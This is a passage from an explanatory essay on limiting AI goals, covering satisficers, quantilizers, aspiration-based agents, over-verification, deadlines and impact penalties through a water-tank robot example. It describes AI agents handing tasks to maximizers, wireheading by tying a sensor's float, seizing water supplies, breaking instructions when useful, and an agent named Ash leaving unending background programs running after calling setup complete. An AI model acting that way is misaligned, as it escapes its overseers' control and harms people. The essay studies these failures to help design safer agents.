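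This shows that the satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it has to. One commenter objected that a satisficer already above its standard has no incentive to change. Another gave a case in which a satisficer does have one. Sally, who wants at least nine paperclips on average, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she would average 8.5 and fall short of her standard. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and average nine. She can therefore meet her standard only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

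Sally's trouble comes from judging each offer separately. A robot that applies a 0.9 threshold afresh after two lucky pours makes the same mistake. If Sally chose a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers that plan ahead would often behave like maximizers. But, as another commenter replied, when several strategies meet the standard, such a satisficer can still choose among them in its usual way.

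We can apply Armstrong's argument to capture basins, though he wasn't writing about them. Suppose each pour delivers exactly what the robot chose, and the robot is somewhere in the basin. Because the basin was calculated backward from the target, at least one ordinary pour will keep the task achievable. The robot therefore never needs to become a maximizer to finish, so Sally's reason for rewriting herself no longer applies.

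A robot that has to reach a target is still permitted to hand the job to a maximizer. Suppose the robot can also hand over to a program that maximizes the chance of a full tank. The program will succeed from any state in the basin, so handing over belongs in the table of permitted actions. If the robot starts with an empty tank and four pours, and chooses at random among its permitted actions, it hands over with probability one-third at each of its first three moves. If it needs a fourth move, the probability is one-third at seven litres and one-half at six or eight, where only one pour is permitted. The chance that it hands over at some point is 22 in 27, or about 81 per cent.

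A program with a worse goal may also qualify. For example, a program that pours as much water as possible will take an empty tank through three, six, nine and twelve litres. It reaches the target before it causes an overflow, so it succeeds by the definition of a capture basin. From two litres with three pours left, it goes to five, eight and eleven and misses the target, so the table rules out handing over to it there. If the robot also had to keep the floor dry afterwards, this program would be excluded everywhere, but the one that maximizes the chance of a full tank would not.

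An agent may also have a practical reason to hand over to a maximizer. It can be in the basin without knowing how to reach the target, and working that out can take a lot of computation. If building a maximizer takes less, an agent with limited time might prefer to do that. Of the points in Armstrong's argument, this is the one that the capture basin model answers least well.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer is willing to remain one or to build another, but it is equally willing to build a maximizer. To prevent this, a constraint set could forbid the agent to build optimizers, but such a rule is hard to write. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular temperature, so the rule needs some way to tell acceptable devices from dangerous ones.

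### Aiming for an average

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a paper from the SatisfIA project, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design an agent that never treats more as better. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which in the simplest version is a number that some total should equal on average.

In one of the project's examples, a household robot goes shopping for apples with an aspiration of 2.5. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability two-thirds. It can also stay at home. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two.

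The robot works backwards to find the lowest and highest average it could achieve after each action. It then gives each action its own aspiration, the number in that action's range closest to 2.5.

| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Aspiration for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the robot picks one action whose aspiration is at or below 2.5 and one whose aspiration is at or above it. It may make this choice in any way it likes. If it picks staying at home and walking, it mixes them so that the average comes out right. The probability of walking is

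p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6

If it walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of three and buys one pack. Five-sixths of three is 2.5.

If the robot picks public transport instead, it needs no mixture at this step, because that action's aspiration is already 2.5. Since 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from two to four, the robot's next aspiration is the number a quarter of the way along the range in its new state. At the market, where the range is three to six, that number is 3.75, so the robot buys two packs with probability one-quarter and otherwise one. If it misses the market, its aspiration is zero. The average is two-thirds of 3.75, which is again 2.5.

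This procedure gives the right average whenever the starting aspiration is within the range the robot can achieve. The proof works backwards from the end, showing that neither mixing actions nor passing on the aspiration changes the average. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of a finite environment and that no state can occur twice, which including a clock in the state would ensure.

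Dima and colleagues extend the method to several totals at once. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at an average of no more than one euro each, becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost. The agent plans with a few reference policies whose average results surround a point in that set. It then chooses a candidate action freely and mixes in others to correct for it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model, although there is no proven limit on how much the step that finds the reference policies needs.

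This lets the agent use other criteria when it picks candidates, such as staying close to what people usually do. Dima and colleagues advise against taking any of these criteria to an extreme, for the same reason they avoid maximizing the total.

Learning such a policy by trial and error is harder than learning to maximize, because the agent must estimate the highest and lowest averages accurately, not just identify the best action. In the project's early experiments, learning showed promise in simple choice problems but did poorly in more complex environments.

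### An average is not a trajectory

The robot never comes home with 2.5 apples. It brings none, three or six, and only the average over many trips is right.

This hardly matters for groceries, but the project's members give a more worrying example. The simplest way to hit a target average is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize throughout. An AI told to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by mean global temperature, might so choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm looks for intermediate actions to avoid such extremes, but a guarantee about the average alone doesn't rule them out.

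In the tank problem, suppose the robot has to pour 9.5 litres on average. In half of its runs it could pour two litres four times, ending at eight. In the other half it could pour two litres once and then three litres three times, so that the level goes from two to five to eight to eleven. The average is 9.5, in the middle of the target, yet every run leaves the tank too low or overflowing. This plan fails under the definition of a capture basin because each run's trajectory has to reach the target by itself, so a surplus in one run can't make up for a shortage in another.

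A comment on Armstrong's article makes a similar point about thresholds. A one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields ten paperclips on average, so a satisficer that requires an average of nine would accept it. If no outcome could count for more than nine paperclips, the gamble would be worth almost nothing.

Dima and colleagues' framework can avoid the problem by counting events instead of litres. The user names some desirable final states and some undesirable ones, and asks for each desirable event to have a probability of at least α and each undesirable one a probability of at most β. With k desirable events among d in all, the set of acceptable results is

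[α, 1]ᵏ × [0, β]ᵈ⁻ᵏ

The tank's owner might ask for at least a 0.95 chance of a full tank and at most a 0.01 chance of an overflow. The plan that alternates between eight and eleven litres fails both requirements. Meeting them is close to a reach-avoid problem with a probability threshold, as long as the final state records any overflow along the way.

The two approaches still differ in whether the agent may fail on purpose. If the owner sets the aspiration at exactly 0.95, a robot that could always fill the tank would have to fail on purpose in one run out of twenty. A range from 0.95 to 1 allows such failures but doesn't require them. An agent that follows the table of permitted pours completes the task every time if its jug never fails.

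### Quantilizers

We can limit how hard the agent searches instead of changing its goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if that caused a crash.

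A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people tend to take when doing the same job. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top portion, say the best 1 per cent. Any particular action is then at most a hundred times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If people cause a crash once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand.

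The same limit applies to handing the job to a maximizer, if people seldom do that. Arbital considers this the important idea in quantilizing, since an ordinary satisficer is indifferent between building a maximizer and doing the work itself. But it also notes that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run results if they are very unlikely under the base distribution.

A quantilizer has no target and no point at which its work is complete, but we can combine it with a capture basin. This combination is an inference, not part of Taylor's proposal. Suppose people toss a coin to choose between pouring two and three litres, and stop when the tank is full. Starting from empty with four pours, they succeed three-quarters of the time. A robot that imitates only their successful runs always fills the tank, and no run is more than four-thirds as likely as it was for the people. If the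 people would hand the job to a maximizer once in a million times, this robot does so at most 1.34 times in a million, whereas the robot that chose at random from its table does so about 81 per cent of the time.

The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If people succeed only once in a million attempts, imitating their successes can make a rare and dangerous method a million times as likely as it is among all their attempts.

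### When the standard is too high

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study what happens when a satisficer's standard is out of reach. Their agent faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying off, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. It gives each option the value

I = ρ(r − S)

where ρ is the option's share of the trials so far, r is its average reward and S is the standard. The agent then takes the option with the highest value. If an option exceeds the standard, using it more makes its value higher, so the agent tends to settle on it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and the ones that the agent has seldom tried look least bad. The agent therefore keeps switching.

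Suppose a robot has two jugs, and lands 90 per cent of its pours with one and 50 per cent with the other. With a standard of 0.7, it eventually settles on the better jug. With a standard of 1, which requires every pour to land, the better jug falls short by 0.1 and the worse one by 0.5. The rule balances these shortfalls by using the better jug five times as often. The robot therefore keeps using the worse jug for about one pour in six, however much evidence it collects, and lands only 83 per cent of its pours, which makes it less reliable than it is with a standard of 0.7.

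Shinriki and colleagues found this pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight options, whose chances of paying off were drawn at random. When the standard was fixed at 1, the agent's loss compared with always choosing the best option grew steadily throughout the simulation. A version that lowered its standard based on the evidence lost less.

That version caps the standard just above the best option's record, and the gap narrows as evidence builds up against the others. With the two jugs, if their records match their true rates, ten pours from the worse one lower the standard from 1 to about 0.902. The robot then uses the better jug almost all the time, as a maximizer would. Lowering the standard this way stops the endless switching, but the robot still won't settle for a jug that works 70 per cent of the time unless its owner sets the standard at 0.7.

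Simon suggested that a chooser can also respond to failure by keeping its standard and looking for more options. He thought more persistent choosers would rely on this more. The robot might borrow jugs or find another tap, but if nothing can meet the standard, the search could go on indefinitely. A robot that has calculated a capture basin can avoid such a search when its starting state lies outside the basin, because the calculation shows that no plan in the model will work. The bandit agent has no model, so it can discover that its standard is too high only by trying and failing.

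## Why might an agent keep acting after it has reached the goal?

A robot can finish filling its tank without being certain that it has finished. For all it knows, its last pour failed or its gauge is stuck. If it cares only about the probability that it has succeeded, and can always raise that probability slightly by doing something more, it may never stop.

An agent might keep checking whether it has reached its goal, which we can call over-verification. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to test repeatedly whether there really are 32 and whether they all meet the specification. Each batch of tests adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests, unless some other action has a higher expected utility.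 In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the number to a million and adds that the agent might always suspect that it had hallucinated the paperclips.

Yudkowsky's example in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* comes from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores one point if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1pm, and nothing otherwise. It keeps pouring until the workshop floods, even though its goal looks like a task, with a single cauldron, a deadline and a highest possible score. The broomstick maximizes its expected score, and it can't be certain that the cauldron is full because its cameras or memory might be faulty, so it keeps adding buckets of water to make success slightly more likely.

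Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the same cauldron example and adds two more doubts, that the cauldron might leak and that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares attributes the problem to maximizing an expectation, which makes a goal open-ended even when its score has a maximum.

An agent that has reached its goal will never stop acting as long as four conditions hold: it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, it is never certain that it has succeeded, some available action would make success more likely, and no cost or competing aim outweighs the gain.

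The premise about certainty is hard to dispute, because no finite amount of evidence can raise the probability that the tank is full to one if the robot could have seen the same evidence with the tank not full. Doubt can also arise without sensors. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's paperclips, points out that an agent asked for ten decimal places of pi might doubt its own arithmetic.

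The premise about costs is much less secure. Bostrom makes the argument only for an agent that would face "no relevant cost". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, omits this condition and describes gaining certainty about ten paperclips as always more valuable than stopping.

Whether another action would help depends on how the designer writes the goal. Another bucket can't hurt the broomstick's score, because any level above 90 per cent counts as success, but another pour into the full ten-litre tank would overflow it. The robot can still check the tank's level, but checking helps only if the result might change what the robot does. In a footnote, Bostrom makes the general point that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision.

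### What another check is worth

Suppose the tank held six litres and the robot has just poured in three more with its unreliable jug, so the tank now holds nine litres with probability 0.9 and six litres otherwise. The robot has one pour left. It also has a sensor that reads either "full" or "not full" and is right 99 per cent of the time. After one "full" reading, the probability that the tank is full is

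(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9989

A "full" reading is 99 times as likely when the tank is full as when it isn't. If the sensor's errors are independent, each "full" reading therefore multiplies the odds that the tank is full by 99.

| "Full" readings in a row | Odds that the tank is full | Probability | Most that further action can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
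| 1 | 891 to 1 | 0.9989 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 88,209 to 1 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 8.7 million to 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

The last column shows the remaining doubt. The probability cannot exceed one, so if success is worth one point, the robot can gain at most 0.0011 points by acting after the first "full" reading. If any further action would lose it more than that, it stops. A robot that needs only a probability of 0.99 can stop then even if further action loses no points.

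The gain from checking again is smaller than the remaining doubt, and a single extra reading gains nothing by itself because it can't change what the robot should do. A pour might overflow a full tank, so the robot should use its last pour only if the tank is more likely to be short than full. If the second reading contradicts the first, the odds that the tank is full fall back to 9 to 1, and the robot still shouldn't pour.

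If the robot takes up to two more readings and pours if both are "not full", its chance of success rises by about 0.0009. The first reading raised that chance far more, from 0.9 to 0.981, because the robot would have poured if that reading had been "not full". A robot with no pours left and no way to get more has no reason to check.

A maximizer that loses nothing by taking readings and has a spare pour can still have a reason to keep checking, because a long enough run of "not full" readings would change its decision. But the value of looking for such a run falls by a factor of about 100 with each "full" reading.

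### A target for beliefs

If the robot must be at least 99% sure that the tank is full, its belief has to reach a target, as the water level does. We can therefore describe a capture basin of beliefs, although this is an inference from the two subjects and not an established part of viability theory. The state is the probability b that the tank is full, together with the number of readings left. The target contains every b that is at least the required probability q.

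When q is 0.99, the robot needs odds of at least 99 to 1. Each "full" reading multiplies the odds by 99, so with one reading left, the basin contains every belief of at least 0.5. With two readings left it extends down to 0.01, and with three to about 0.0001.

A robot in this basin can reach the target but isn't certain to, because it doesn't control what the sensor reads. Starting from 0.9, it gets a "full" reading with probability 0.892, and its belief rises to 0.9989. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.083. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.9, because observation alone never changes the average if the robot's model is correct. So a robot that only looks has at most a b/q chance of ever reaching the target, or about 91 per cent here. To do better, it has to pour more water when the evidence suggests that the tank isn't full.

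Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, show how much difference such a threshold makes. Their agent faces a bandit problem, like the robot with two jugs, and an option is good enough if its average reward is at least M. The agent accepts an option once the probability that it is good enough exceeds 1 − δ. If δ is zero, the agent never stops exploring. If δ is above zero, it settles on acceptable options after a finite time. The number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to

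log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the gap between the standard M and the average reward of an option that falls short of it. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this figure, while halving the gap quadruples it.

Reverdy and colleagues' agent can have the same standard M in both cases, so accepting a lower reward isn't enough to make it stop exploring. It also has to accept some doubt about whether it has met the standard. The broomstick's two-valued score doesn't allow for that doubt. Arbital's remedy is to let the broomstick carry out any policy that fills the cauldron with probability at least 0.95, and then do no more.

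According to the forum post, a threshold does not just move the problem, because an agent that has to be 99 per cent sure that the tank is full does not also have to be sure that it is 99 per cent sure. The program compares a stored probability with 0.99 and halts when the number is high enough, whether or not the agent has any belief about that number.

A threshold allows the robot to stop but doesn't require it to, as with the other satisficers. One commenter suggests that when several actions meet the threshold, the agent should choose among them at random, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. If that preference is firm, the robot stops after one "full" reading, because doing nothing already gives it a 0.9989 chance of success.

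The rule also has to apply to the whole agent. Arbital and Soares warn that a system with a limited goal may contain a subprocess that maximizes something else, such as efficient use of memory. The tank's threshold would not make that subprocess stop.

### Shared errors and altered evidence

Repeated readings are much less useful when the same fault can affect all of them. Suppose the sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having jammed, in which case it reads "full" whatever the tank holds. Two "full" readings then bring the probability that the tank is full to 0.99988 instead of 0.99999, and more readings never raise it much further. A long run of "full" readings eventually lowers it. A working sensor should make a mistake about once in a hundred readings, so 500 "full" readings in a row suggest that it has jammed, and the probability falls to 0.986.

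With a threshold of 0.99, the robot still stops after one reading, but with a threshold of 0.9999, this sensor can never provide enough evidence, and the robot has to look for another kind, perhaps by weighing the tank. Some doubts are even harder to remove. If the robot's memory is faulty, for example, a new instrument won't help much, because the robot has to remember the new reading too.

The robot can also stop too soon because its model is wrong. If the sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, one "full" reading gives a probability of 0.988, which is just below the threshold, but the robot calculates that it has passed the threshold.

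The robot may also be unsure what its owner meant by "full", and better instruments can't resolve that doubt. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* expects this kind of doubt to outweigh doubt about the count, and suggests that any reasonable system would ask the user. Another replies that an agent seeking maximal confidence would ask the user and then keep looking for other ways to be sure.

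An agent might also meet a belief target by altering its own evidence. Suppose the robot ties the sensor's float in the raised position. If it remembers doing so, it gains nothing, because the sensor now reads "full" regardless of the water level and the odds stay at 9 to 1. But if it can erase that memory, or overwrite its stored probability with 0.999, it reaches the target without adding water. The forum commenters call this wireheading, by analogy with an animal that stimulates the reward centre of its own brain.

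Arbital's wording offers some protection because its 0.95 applies to the probability that the cauldron will be full. A robot that uses its present beliefs to judge plans this way can predict that overwriting its memory won't fill the cauldron. It can still use its later belief to decide when to stop, as long as it never treats raising that belief as the goal. This protection depends on the robot evaluating its plans correctly, and it doesn't prevent a fault from changing the stored number.

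### Deadlines

The broomstick flooded the workshop despite its 1pm deadline because nothing limited what it did before then. A deadline does limit how long an agent has a reason to act. If the goal is a full tank at 1pm, nothing the robot does at 2pm can help, so by Bostrom's footnote another check at 2pm is worthless. This applies only if the goal concerns the tank, because a robot whose goal is to be 99.99 per cent sure that the tank was full at 1pm could keep investigating all afternoon.

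A deadline may reduce an agent's total effort or only make the agent act sooner, depending on how much of the work can be done earlier. A robot that takes one sensor reading a minute can take only ten before a ten-minute deadline. The deadline restricts it far less if it can buy a hundred sensors and read them all at once, or if it receives its instructions a week ahead and can spend the week preparing. A short deadline with little notice reduces the total effort, since some things can't be done in ten minutes, but it also gives a maximizer a reason to do as much as it can in that time.

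Taken strictly, the premise about certainty also applies to the clock. If there is one chance in a thousand that the clock is fast and 1pm hasn't arrived, a robot with one "full" reading could still gain up to about a millionth of a point by acting. That is enough to keep the robot going if acting carries no penalty, although almost any penalty would outweigh it. Cutting the robot's power with a timer it can't affect avoids the problem, because the robot doesn't have to decide that time is up.

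In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a goal with time pressure but no deadline. An agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its mind or hoarding resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to seek power. The example is part of a wider argument that an agent won't pursue everything that would help it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, for example, but Gallow doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it.

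In the milk example, "as soon as possible" makes the agent hurry to the shop but sets no limit on checking once it has apparently delivered the milk. Checking delays nothing if you already have your milk. If you don't, perhaps because the carton contains cream, finding out sooner lets the agent bring the right one sooner. A commenter on the forum post proposes a goal that does limit checking, which is to make 32 paperclips and halt as quickly as possible. Each extra test then postpones the halt, so the agent stops when the delay matters more than the remaining doubt.

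### Costs and other aims

Requiring an agent to halt quickly penalizes time, and a designer can penalize energy use or computation in the same way. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) describes an agent that is indifferent to computation time, and notes that an algorithm that never terminates would satisfy such an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats termination as one of many decisions about limited resources, alongside how much computation, money and human attention to spend on choosing an action.

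If the checks are independent, even a tiny penalty for each one is enough to make the robot stop. At 0.0001 points per reading, it stops after two "full" readings, because resolving the remaining doubt would gain it fewer points than another reading would lose. If the penalty is ten thousand times smaller, it stops after four. Bostrom warns that safeguards may take fewer and fewer resources as an agent's technology improves, so that it keeps adding them despite steeply diminishing returns. The sensor example suggests that this decline matters less for repeated readings than for doubts that the readings can't remove. If a doubt of 0.0001 remains because the sensor may have jammed, the robot might give up as much as 0.0001 points to resolve it, which could allow a large investigation if the penalty for using energy is very small.

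We also can't assume that an agent will have such costs. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligent agent's costs will be low means assuming something about its desires. The same is true of assuming that they will be high. If the agent cares only about the tank, using a city's electricity is a cost to it only if this makes the tank less likely to be full. The designer has to write the cost into the goal, and a commenter on the forum post adds that it must also cover any agents the first one creates to act for it. A fixed budget, like the robot's four pours, avoids having to decide how large the cost should be, although the agent may still use the whole budget.

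Another aim can have the same effect as a penalty for acting. Suppose a second tank holds six litres. One pour gives it a 0.9 chance of being full, while further work on the first tank can gain at most 0.0011, so the robot moves on. Similarly, people seldom count their paperclips all night because they have other things to do. But if all the robot's aims are limited, it eventually runs out of them. Once it has filled ten tanks and had one "full" reading from each, it is still slightly unsure about each tank and has nothing else to do. Only an aim that never runs out would keep it from returning to the tanks, and a robot with such an aim no longer has a limited task.

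A recurring goal keeps giving the agent other work to do. Suppose the robot has to fill the tank every morning for a year, scoring one point each time. An elaborate check on the first morning can gain at most 0.0011 points, while anything that stops the robot from working again could lose it up to 364 points. The check is therefore not worth making if it has more than about a three-in-a-million chance of ending the job, for instance by using up the water supply or provoking the owner to switch the robot off.

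This works less well as the year goes on. On the last morning the robot has no future points to protect, so it has the same reason to keep checking as it did with a single tank. If there is no last morning, the job never ends, and the robot has a reason to protect its ability to carry on, as it would with a target it had to hold. The robot might also check in ways that don't put later mornings at risk.

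### Dropping a goal

Another approach is to give the agent a rule for when to drop its goal. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* includes such a rule in a logical theory of intention, meant as both a specification for artificial agents and an approximate account of human action. According to Wooldridge's summary, *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), an agent has a "persistent goal" if it wants something to become true and believes that it isn't true yet. The agent may not drop the goal until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never will.

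An agent with a persistent goal of filling a tank tries again if an attempt fails. Once it believes the tank is full, it no longer has that goal, because a persistent goal by definition requires the agent to believe that the tank isn't full yet. A maximizer has no equivalent step, so when its probability that the tank is full rises from 0.9989 to 0.99999, it is still trying to raise it, as it would be at any value below one.

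The rule also covers failure. A robot with an empty tank and only two pours left can drop the goal because it knows it can't reach nine litres. The rule is less helpful when success is merely unlikely. If the robot needs three pours in a row to succeed, the goal is still possible, so the rule requires it to keep trying.

In this definition, belief is all or nothing. To apply it to the robot with the sensor, a designer has to decide how probable something must be before the robot counts as believing it, so the threshold q is still needed. If the designer requires certainty, the robot can never drop the goal as achieved and will over-verify again.

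Beliefs can also change after the agent has dropped a goal. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007) extends another formal framework so that an agent can take up a goal again after wrongly believing it impossible. It also sketches how agents could drop goals that they believe they have achieved. It makes sense for the robot to return to an empty tank if someone finds another jug of water for it.

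It is harder to keep the robot from returning to a tank that it believed was full. If the robot drops the goal at a belief of 0.9989 but keeps watching the sensor, it will eventually get a false "not full" reading. If that reading comes next, its belief falls to 0.9, which is below the threshold of 0.99, so it takes up the goal again and goes back to checking. The robot can avoid this by ignoring the sensor after it drops the goal, but then it will miss a real leak.

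## Do constraints and deadlines make a task harmless?

A robot can fill its tank without an overflow, finish before its deadline and switch itself off, yet still flood the flat downstairs because it got its water by pulling a pipe off the wall. This run is a success by the definition of a capture basin, because the constraint set covers only what the designer put into it, which here was the level of the tank and the number of pours.

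### Harms that nobody listed

The state of the tank has no entry for pipes, so no constraint can cover them. A designer could add an entry, but every extra variable makes the basin harder to compute, and the list of things a robot might damage has no obvious end. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers an AI that has to paint every car on Earth pink. It must not shoot people who stand between the painter and the car, run them over by accident, or choose poisonous paint because it costs less.

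In the paint example, the damage depends on how the agent chooses among plans that all succeed. Suppose a safe paint and a poisonous one both satisfy the listed constraints, and the poisonous one costs less. An agent that picks at random uses the poisonous paint half the time, and an agent that minimizes cost uses it every time. Indifference between successful plans therefore reduces the expected damage, but not enough.

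*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about agents that maximize a stand-in for what people want. Unless the designer specifies the stand-in with an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe, with worse results than if it had ignored the stand-in. The theorem is about maximizers, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that stops at a target, but a short list of constraints lacks detail in the same way.

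*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents benign tasks and uses separate automatic tests to check whether they finished and whether they caused unintended harm. On average the agents completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, but their rate of safe success was only 37 per cent. The tasks were chosen to bring out this failure, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

One remedy is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 201 tasks. Each task specifies which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. Any other change counts as collateral damage. For the tank, the list might contain the jug, the kitchen tap and the tank. If the designer forgets to list something, the robot may be unable to finish, but this is usually less harmful than a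 flood. The list can still permit harm, for example if the kitchen tap shares a water supply with a dialysis machine.

### Effects that start after the end

If the robot fills the tank by opening a valve, and switches itself off at nine litres without closing the valve, the water keeps flowing.

In Yudkowsky's version, an AI fills a cauldron by building a self-replicating robot, which goes on to flood inhabited areas. Switching off the AI would not switch off the robot. He therefore wants an "abort" button that also stops anything the AI has set going, and suggests that the AI follow only plans it can convert fairly quickly, at any time, into low-impact plans.

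*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which a user asked an AI agent called Ash to monitor files. Ash started two background programs, a monitor and an updater, and said the setup was complete. Both programs were loops with no condition for ending. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources and be hard to shut down, but it left the existing two running.

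In the language of viability theory, a designer could shrink the target to the states that stay safe without the agent:

C′ = { x ∈ C : if the agent does nothing more, x(s) ∈ K for all s ≥ 0 }

This condition is an inference from the earlier definitions. It is stricter than Monnet and colleagues' condition, under which the system may need further control to stay in K. If the state includes the valve's position, a full tank with the valve open is in C but not in C′, so the robot has to close the valve to finish the task. But the designer still has to know that valves matter and predict how they will behave after the robot leaves.

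### Power gathered before the deadline

Extra resources can be useful even for a goal with a narrow target and a deadline. A robot with an empty tank and two pours left is outside the capture basin, but would be inside if it could get a third pour. The deadline may not rule out seizing the building's water supply, which might take only two minutes.

In the example of the unreliable jug, a maximizer always has a use for more water, while a robot with a threshold needs only enough to meet it. Neither has a reason to give back the water supply afterwards unless the designer makes returning it part of the target. A robot that has switched itself off can't use the supply, but it may still control it when it gets its next task.

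Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should not want more resources than the task needs, and should ask the user before acquiring more. A budget such as four pours has the same effect only if the robot can't add to it.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that language-model agents seldom broke instructions when doing so was useful for their task. Violations became more likely when breaking the instructions was more useful or when the task couldn't be completed otherwise, and these changes had more effect than raising the stakes. We would expect this if being outside the basin gives an agent a reason to cheat, although the study found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically against their users.

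### Parts without limits

A limited goal for the whole robot doesn't limit the goals of its parts. Suppose a separate program fetches the water, and its designer scored it on litres per minute. When the robot requests nine litres, the program raises the pressure to deliver them as fast as possible. The tank gets its nine litres on time, but the pressure bursts a pipe behind the wall.

To prevent this, the program needs its own target and constraints, such as three litres within a minute at no more than normal pressure. So does any program it calls. The robot's deadline won't necessarily help, because a part that runs on another computer may keep running after the robot has switched off.

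A safety feature can itself be open-ended. Yudkowsky points out that a low-impact AI might paint one car and then try as hard as possible to push its other effects towards zero, which could cause problems. He would prefer mild optimization here too, so that the AI stops reducing its impact once it is small enough.

### Penalizing impact

If a designer can't list every harm, perhaps the agent can avoid large effects of all kinds. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give it the utility function

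U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters.

Like the penalty for overflows, the penalty for impact works only if u has an upper bound. Otherwise, the agent could make up for a large impact with a large success. If u runs from zero to one, the agent never accepts an impact above 1/μ. For example, when μ is 10, any plan with an impact above 0.1 scores less than zero, and the agent can score zero by doing nothing.

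Defining R is harder, because every action moves particles about and small changes can grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to swing a close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same. They therefore compare probabilities, and count an effect only if someone could have predicted it from knowing that the AI was on.

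The comparison also needs a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world some probability, they send the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) discusses other baselines. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent may be penalized for changes it didn't cause, so a robot might have a reason to stop its owner from taking a bath. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids penalizing the same effect repeatedly and gives inaction no penalty.

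One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be a complete list of their values, X the event that the AI comes on, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Then

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

They hope that a powerful AI couldn't do much without disturbing some of these facts. But taken literally, the formula can give a disaster a score near zero. Suppose the list contains 30 unrelated coin tosses and whether the kitchen has flooded, and that the kitchen floods if and only if the AI is on. Each complete list then has a probability of at most about one in a billion, with or without the AI, so R is also about one in a billion. Taking half the sum of the differences in probability over all the lists would instead give an impact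 of one, the highest possible. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of their formula.

A later method compares abilities instead of facts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Its reward for action a in state s is

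r(s, a) − λ · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀) | / scale(s)

where r is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is the best discounted score it could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, a₀ is a baseline action such as waiting, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Seizing the building's water supply would make the robot much better at filling baths. If that is one of the auxiliary goals, the robot pays for the seizure even if it never fills a bath, so this penalty bears directly on power gathered before a deadline.

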